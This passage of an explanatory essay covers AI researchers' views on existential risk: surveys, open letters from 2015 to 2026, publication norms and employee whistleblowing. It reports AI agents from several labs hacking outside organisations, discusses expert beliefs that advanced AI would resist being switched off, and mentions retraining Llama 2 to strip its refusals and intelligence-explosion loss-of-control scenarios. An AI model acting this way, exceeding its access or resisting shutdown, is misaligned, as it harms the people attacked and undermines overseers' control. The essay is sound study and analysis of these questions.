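Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself, and they want more precaution.

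The evidence shows that these beliefs go together, but not that researchers fall into two camps. Field measured correlations between statements and did not sort people into groups. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents are probably somewhere between the two camps. At least 19 per cent must have said both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those answers are consistent if the catastrophe they have in mind is misuse.

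Academics, engineers and safety researchers hardly differ over whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ a great deal over whether people could switch it off anyway. The comparison is rough, because the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people (each average is a whole number of sevenths). But it suggests that sceptics doubt AI's ability to resist being switched off more than they doubt that it will develop a drive to preserve itself.

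### What 21 per cent of them knew

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21 per cent knew it fairly well or very well, 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and probably more.

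Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. With about 100 respondents, the true figure could plausibly be anything from −0.04 to −0.41. The contrast was sharper for the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Safety researchers contribute to these differences, because their job requires them to know the vocabulary and most of them chose that job because they were worried.

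### Four readings

Halfway through the survey, each person read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Before and after reading it, they said how much they agreed with the same nine statements.

The first passage came from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which was also among Gates's eight. Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as moonshine in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction within a day. He argues that a machine told to optimise some things will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about. The second came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), in which Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The third came from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,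 who extrapolates from the trend in computing power to superintelligence within a few years. Field chose it as a vivid and emotional scenario. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a WIRED news article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Readers became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between passages. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. It ranked in the middle in Gates's pilot, so its rating depends partly on which passages it is compared with. Several readers disliked being asked to extrapolate from a graph. One wrote that if trends could predict the future, "I would be a very rich man investing in the stock market."

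Only 87 people got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each passage. For two groups of n people, with the usual standard of significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 22 people in each group, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was about 0.85 standard deviations. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, that is a whole point on the five-point scale, the distance from neutral to disagreement. A few minutes' reading would have to be remarkably persuasive to shift opinion that far. The frightening health messages mentioned earlier have an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and a test of this size would miss an effect that small about five times out of six. To detect it reliably, Field would have needed about 750 people to finish the survey, which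 would have taken more than 9,000 invitations at the same rates of response and dropout.

Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive. If most people's answers are stable, it can perhaps detect a shift of half a standard deviation, which is still a large effect. Field treats the small shifts as support for the idea that the world views are robust and that people may be defensive, but the result is equally compatible with a modest effect that the survey was too small to detect.

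The passages also differ in author, subject, age and tone all at once, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. If Russell's passage had clearly won, nobody could have said whether readers were responding to his argument or to his name, which they knew from a textbook. The test therefore gives almost no guidance on whether researchers respond better to reasons or to feeling.

### Does ignorance cause doubt?

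Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. But it is at least as plausible that scepticism causes the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about how to control it.

Gates's interviews are better evidence on this, because everyone interviewed heard the argument. About 57 of the 97 researchers had never come across the term AI alignment, and 30 of those, just over half, accepted the alignment argument after Gates explained it for a few minutes. Of the 40 or so who knew the term, about 25 accepted it, a little over 60 per cent. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the doubt, but the gap between the two groups is much smaller than one might expect.

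Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. In Field's survey, 63 per cent barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. Some people also know the arguments thoroughly without being persuaded by them. LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019, and Bengio, who also took part, continued his work for three more years.

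Beliefs about when AGI will arrive probably influence both researchers' reading and their concern. The researchers who told Gates that AGI would never come were more likely to reject the arguments, and the most common reason they gave was that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. Explaining instrumental convergence doesn't address that reason, but demonstrating a much more capable system might, as it did for Bengio.

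Sceptics could also use Field's reasoning to argue that worry comes from ignorance of engineering, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The same handful of safety researchers weakens that inference too. In Gates's results, by contrast, researchers who accepted the arguments had a higher h-index on average, a measure of how much other scientists cite their work. Neither pattern is strong enough to show that one side understands the subject better.

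Gates and Field both hoped to make researchers take the risks more seriously. One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* objected to the assumption that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work, and wrote that it would be worth knowing why knowledgeable people have different priorities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) addresses that question by breaking speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Six speakers argued that researchers and institutions avoid the subject through denial, self-censorship or wishful thinking. Two argued that fiction and culture had taught the public to be afraid. Both are explanations of why other people are wrong, and a speaker can give either one without answering anyone's argument.

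*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) again uses the before-and-after method, but with the audience of a public event instead of AI researchers. It also compares earlier polls that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70 per cent of American voters agreed in 2023, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls differ in date, setting and respondents, but they don't support the idea that more education by itself makes people more worried.

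Gates's interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and Field's survey took place in the second half of 2024 at the earliest, judging by its readings. Both came well before AI agents attacked a real company. Researchers who wanted to see the problem in an existing system before working on it can now see it in one.

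## Open letters from 2015 to 2026 and how many researchers agree

Gates and Field collected researchers' opinions privately. Thousands of people in the field have also signed open letters, some of which ask for much more than others.

| Letter | Organiser | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Over 8,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Musk | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Musk gave $10 million for such research |
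| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Over 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority | Political leaders quoted it |
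| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 50,000, including Hinton and Bengio | A ban until science and the public support going ahead | Companies carried on |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Laboratory employees | Over 1,300 employees, including Amodei | US support for developing ways to slow automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Researchers in universities and companies | Its authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark | Auditors inside companies, speed limits, emergency plans | Hinton and Bengio backed a narrower demand two weeks later |
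| Containment letter, October 2026 | Scientists from 34 countries | 463, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | That models able to hack stay offline by default | The EU had just called its existing law sufficient |

### From more research to a ban

The January 2015 letter came out of a conference the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico. It called for more research, which hardly anyone opposes, so people who now disagree about the danger could all sign. That July the institute published a second letter, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. LeCun signed both. Ten years later governments still had not agreed on a ban.

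The pause letter of March 2023 was the first that would have disrupted companies' plans. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if laboratories refused to stop. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed. He had registered a new AI company two weeks earlier. Researchers who study present harms objected that the letter focused on imagined future harms.

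Two months later David Krueger, the student whose worries Bengio had once ignored, suggested a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its claim was the most alarming in any of these letters, but the statement made no demand. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed.

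In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding international "red lines" by the end of 2026, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Company heads again stayed away. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not join, though the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba did (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*).

The superintelligence statement followed a month later. Its signatories wanted the work prohibited until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the musician Grimes among the first 1,500 or so signatories. The Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. Because the list includes such people, the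 total is better evidence of public support than of agreement among researchers.

### The demands of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

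Everyone who signed worked at a company building advanced AI. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. It included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, as well as recruiters and salespeople. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, was also on it. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names, including Ilya Sutskever.

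In September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote a paper on the same danger with Hinton and Bengio. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Because companies can run many copies of an AI system, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these AI systems would then help build better successors.

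This is I. J. Good's 1959 argument applied to a workforce of AI systems. Whether progress would keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the amount of useful research the AI systems can do, each doubling will come sooner than the last. If the amount less than doubles, each will take longer, even with no people involved. The paper offers evidence that the first case is more likely, but its summary calls that evidence preliminary.

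It proposes much more detailed measures than earlier open letters did. Auditors would work inside the leading companies, and the companies would have to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. The proposals also include safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on new capabilities, research on isolated networks, and ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. Governments would prepare emergency plans for a loss of control.

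The containment letter of 13 October concerns a smaller problem that had already occurred. Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. The signatories, who do not include LeCun, want companies to "air gap" any model capable of hacking, or cut it off from outside networks, until there are standards for connecting it safely. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they also want an international body to set those standards, keep a record of every failure and eventually publish that record. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* adds that they consider voluntary commitments inadequate.

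The demands became more specific over time, though not at every step. The extinction statement asked for less than the pause letter, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked for less than the superintelligence statement. But by October 2026 the scientists were asking for something an inspector could verify by checking whether a model was connected to the internet. Nobody could verify in the same way that the world had made preventing extinction a priority, as the extinction statement asked.

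### What a signature does

A signature on an open letter shows colleagues that someone holds a view and is willing to say so. This is useful if many researchers share a worry but wrongly think few others do, as Bengio suggested when he said that many worried researchers had kept quiet.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed that people's silence can reveal little about their opinions. Suppose one of 100 researchers would sign a letter alone, another would sign if one person already had, another if two had, and so on up to the last, who would need 99. Then all 100 will sign. But if the second researcher needs two earlier signatures instead of one, only the first will sign, although opinion in the group has hardly changed. An organiser can avoid this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them together.

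Publication also creates common knowledge, in which people know a fact, know that others know it, and so on. Two rival researchers may each suspect that the other wants to slow down, but neither can rely on it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that "Pacing the Frontier" "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature that once everyone in China, the United States and the laboratories sees that the rest agree, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

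An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows that correcting such beliefs can change behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. They told half the men how others in their session had answered. About 32 per cent of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Some months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home. An AI company may find it harder to act alone than these men did, because it could fall behind if it slowed down and its competitors did not.

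On the first day, 267 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Anonymous signatures add to the count, but colleagues can't tell whom to talk to and may conclude that signing openly is risky. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic asked for the right to warn the public about risks. The Hill reported that six of them also withheld their names.

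A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec (2023), then students at MIT, interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found that few expected a pause and many were more worried about reckless competition between companies than about extinction. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" also vary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's project "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

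### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, about what they believed and what they thought others believed. A survey has to ask both questions to find pluralistic ignorance. It ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The results cover 327 people who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main venues within three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified.

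Michael and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly lead this century to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed. Agreement was 46 per cent among women and 53 per cent among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority.

Some respondents thought the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected that AI does not make decisions, since people choose the data and the design. "Plausible" is also a weak word that could describe a 1 per cent chance. The result therefore shows that over a third of these researchers did not dismiss catastrophe, but not how likely they thought it was.

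Respondents also guessed how many of their peers would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 20 to 40 per cent. They badly misjudged their peers' views on some technical questions. On average they expected 47 per cent to think that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They correctly expected an almost even split on whether the field should take artificial general intelligence seriously. Michael and colleagues do not point out any large error in the guesses about catastrophe.

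This is weaker evidence of pluralistic ignorance about AI risk than Bengio's account would suggest, but the survey's method can easily miss it. People who have no idea tend to guess near the middle, so their guesses look fairly accurate whenever the true figure is close to half. The survey also measured how researchers expected their colleagues to answer an anonymous questionnaire. A researcher could guess that correctly and still be wrong about who would speak up at a conference.

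### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, give a better idea of how likely researchers think disaster is. Grace and her colleagues contact all, or a large random share, of the researchers who recently published at leading machine learning conferences. They ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, meaning a time "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then assign probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

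| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Think society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which such machines are as likely as not | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Respondents' answers varied widely around the median. In 2022, 48 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, while 25 per cent put the chance at zero. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how Grace's team asked the question.

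The wording of the questions made a surprisingly large difference. Respondents who were asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5 per cent. Others were asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and they gave a median of 10 per cent, even though the second event is only one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more likely. Wording also affected the dates. In 2023 respondents put an even chance on machines outdoing people at every task by 2047, but on machines being able to do every occupation by 2116, though the two sound almost the same. Most researchers have evidently not worked out these numbers in advance, so a difference of a few points between groups means little.

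Few of the researchers replied, which leaves a lot of room for error. For the 2022 round:

lowest possible share = 17% × 48% ≈ 8%

highest possible share = 8% + 83% ≈ 91%

The true share of all the researchers who would say at least 10 per cent could in principle lie anywhere between these two figures. Either extreme is unlikely, because everyone who ignored the invitation would have to hold the same view. But people who find the subject silly may well be less willing to answer a survey about it.

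Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys also gives a rough test of whether the letters changed researchers' views. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between the two surveys, as did ChatGPT. Researchers brought their forecast of high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years, but their median estimate of the danger and their support for safety research didn't change. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, so the groups are not identical. Still, if the letters had greatly changed researchers' views, some change should have appeared in these answers.

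Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is above the median in these surveys but not unusual. LeCun's lack of any concern about extinction is also a minority position, though a large minority shares it. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent could sign the extinction statement without hesitation but might reasonably refuse to support a ban.

### Self-selection, vague wording and signatories who keep building

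Signatories are self-selected, so a long list doesn't show what most researchers think. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. By this measure, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The rest did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the letter or may have feared for their jobs. thezvi replies that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. This is good evidence that the concern reaches the top of the companies, but it can't replace a survey.

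Nate Soares objects to the vague wording of "Pacing the Frontier". He says readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while some signatories mean machines that replace humanity. He also dislikes its opening claim that AI could create "a dramatically better future". He says that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising its effect on commuting.

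thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures and probably no endorsement from OpenAI. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The defence is reasonable, but it has a price. A letter can create common knowledge only of what it says, so this one established that its signatories want the option to slow down. It left open whether they would ever agree on when to use it.

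The most obvious complaint is that many signatories still build what they warn about. Pachocki signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

His defenders can say that he wants everyone to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

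A letter is much more useful if a company that races alone gets only 2 points, perhaps because it too would suffer from an accident. Slowing down is then the best choice as long as the rival does the same, so common knowledge might be enough. In the first case, it isn't enough, and the companies need an agreement that somebody can verify and enforce. The request in "Pacing the Frontier" fits the first case, which suggests that its signatories don't expect goodwill to be sufficient.

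This answers the charge of hypocrisy, since a person can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to follow it alone. The argument is less convincing when a signatory could slow down a little without losing much but doesn't.

### Whether any letter changed conduct

The January 2015 letter was the mildest, but it had the clearest practical result. Within days, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. The institute had set out what kind of research it wanted, and researchers then did some of it. Musk was already worried about AI, though, so he might have paid for safety research without the letter.

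The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a draft of the letter, not conceding to it.

The extinction statement had more effect on politicians than on companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a week before hosting the first international summit on AI safety. Britain had begun planning a government AI taskforce before the statement came out, so the statement probably helped leaders explain and justify something they were already inclined to do.

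The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is hard to isolate because so much else happened that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Axios reports that the day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. A US congressman, Josh Gottheimer, backed it a week later. But Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, gave the hacking incidents as a reason for his support, and Axios attributes OpenAI's later pause in parts of its model development to the same attack. The attack may have caused both the signatures and the changes in policy.

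A letter by biologists did change what scientists did. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. The signatories were leading researchers in the field, and they stopped their own experiments first. Few laboratories could do the work, there was hardly any money in it yet, and the public agencies that funded most of the research could enforce the rules.

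AI companies have far more money at stake, and their employees have mostly asked others, usually governments, to act. Anthropic came closest to Berg's example in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" four months earlier.

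## What researchers may publish and what employees may say

Outsiders learn about the dangers of AI mainly from what companies publish and what their employees say. Since 2019, companies have become much less willing to publish how their models work. Employees now speak more openly about what they fear, though nearly a quarter of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day withheld their names, presumably because they were unsure what their employers would tolerate.

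### When openness was the rule

Machine learning researchers used to put most of their papers online for free, often with the code and before peer review. In 2018 Nature planned a new AI journal that readers would have to pay for, and more than 3,000 researchers promised not to write or review for it. Because papers were open, students anywhere could check a famous laboratory's results. Open publication also helped companies hire, because researchers want other people to read their work.

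In January 2016, a few weeks after he co-founded OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He feared that somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use their work to build an unsafe system. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024.

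### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the text of 8 million web pages. The model could continue an invented opening about scientists who discover unicorns in the Andes, writing a news story that stayed coherent for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others, along with a model about a twelfth the size of GPT-2. It withheld the full model, the data and the training code.

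OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It did not claim that GPT-2 could escape human control. But it called the decision an experiment and said the field would eventually need norms about what to publish, so it was partly practising for more dangerous models.

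Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Critics pointed out that a government or a large company could afford to rebuild GPT-2, so secrecy mostly hindered students and small universities, including people who wanted to study the model's faults.

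Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that summer that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff. He still didn't think the model was very dangerous, but he expected that somebody would one day build one that was, and he didn't want to undermine the habit of caution before then. In August, after the full model had been unavailable to the public for six months, two graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing.

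OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. It reviewed the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) and reported no strong evidence of misuse by then. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories. Those by the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and those by a version half its size scored 6.72, so holding back the last version probably achieved little. Another group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

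The lack of misuse is hard to interpret because nobody could compare what happened with a world in which OpenAI had released everything in February. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or the delay may have given people time to prepare, for instance by building programs that detect machine-written text. Critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and they are probably right about the model itself. But that doesn't refute Leahy's argument for caution, which didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

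### The impact statements of 2020

The decision about GPT-2 covered one company's work, but in 2020 the NeurIPS conference tried requiring every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact". The statement had to cover ethical aspects and future effects on society, though authors could write that this did not apply to their work. The idea owed much to a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who study how people use computers. They wanted reviewers to reject papers that described only the benefits of new technology.

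Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of the statements, which covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Some were much more specific than others about who might suffer and how. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers so that others could compare them by subject, country and type of employer. A safety rule would have to make researchers change or drop projects, and neither study could show whether writing a statement had led anyone to do so.

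NeurIPS dropped the requirement in 2021. Authors now state on a checklist whether they have discussed possible harm to society, and they may answer no if they give a reason. Later versions also cover the safeguards authors have put in place before releasing a model with a high risk of misuse, an issue OpenAI faced with GPT-2. ICML, the other large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024. It also supplies a sentence authors can copy, saying that the work has many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

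An impact statement is hard to write well, because someone who develops a faster training method can't know what people will train with it. The conferences also asked for one only when the work was finished and the researchers wanted to publish it. Funders could ask before the research begins, when changing course is much easier.

### Secrecy and open weights in 2026

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, training data or hardware, and the company cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason then, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months to protect its lead.

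Withholding a finished model is different, because the company gives up sales. Amodei says Anthropic did this with Mythos for four months in 2026. The security argument is that defenders should get a model that is good at finding software flaws before attackers do, because it helps both. Security researchers similarly report a flaw to the software's maker and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing it. This works because a fix is usually ready by then, but 90 days is too short to protect society against convincing propaganda or instructions for making a virus.

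Other companies publish their models' weights, and Chinese developers have released many of the strongest. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Meta's Llama 2 so that it largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

Defenders of open weights answer that a model is dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this added danger marginal risk, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. OpenAI tried to measure it in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. It retrained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk and was not much more capable in those areas than other open models, so OpenAI released the weights.

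This test is sensible for a single release, but danger can build up when everyone uses it. Each new open model adds to what people can already do, so the next one can be slightly more dangerous and still pass. After ten such steps, the total increase could be large. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but LeCun and Bengio disagree about who should set it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

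Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the promises.

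On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
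3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories said ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

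The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide whether the other channels had failed and might publish something that helps hackers or rivals. The signatories partly answered this objection by saying that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should use it first, which gives a company that wants to keep its secrets a reason to set one up.

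Companies made some concessions. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that autumn. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them. But a formal right to raise concerns may not help much if nobody can prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination.

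### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* has the fullest text of his posts. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

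Coxon gave up equity that would have vested two months later. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the suspicion that his warning was meant to promote Anthropic. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, and a slowdown would probably make his shares worth less.

He was objecting to the race among AI companies rather than exposing misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that he had moved to Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government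 action or an industry-wide slowdown. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

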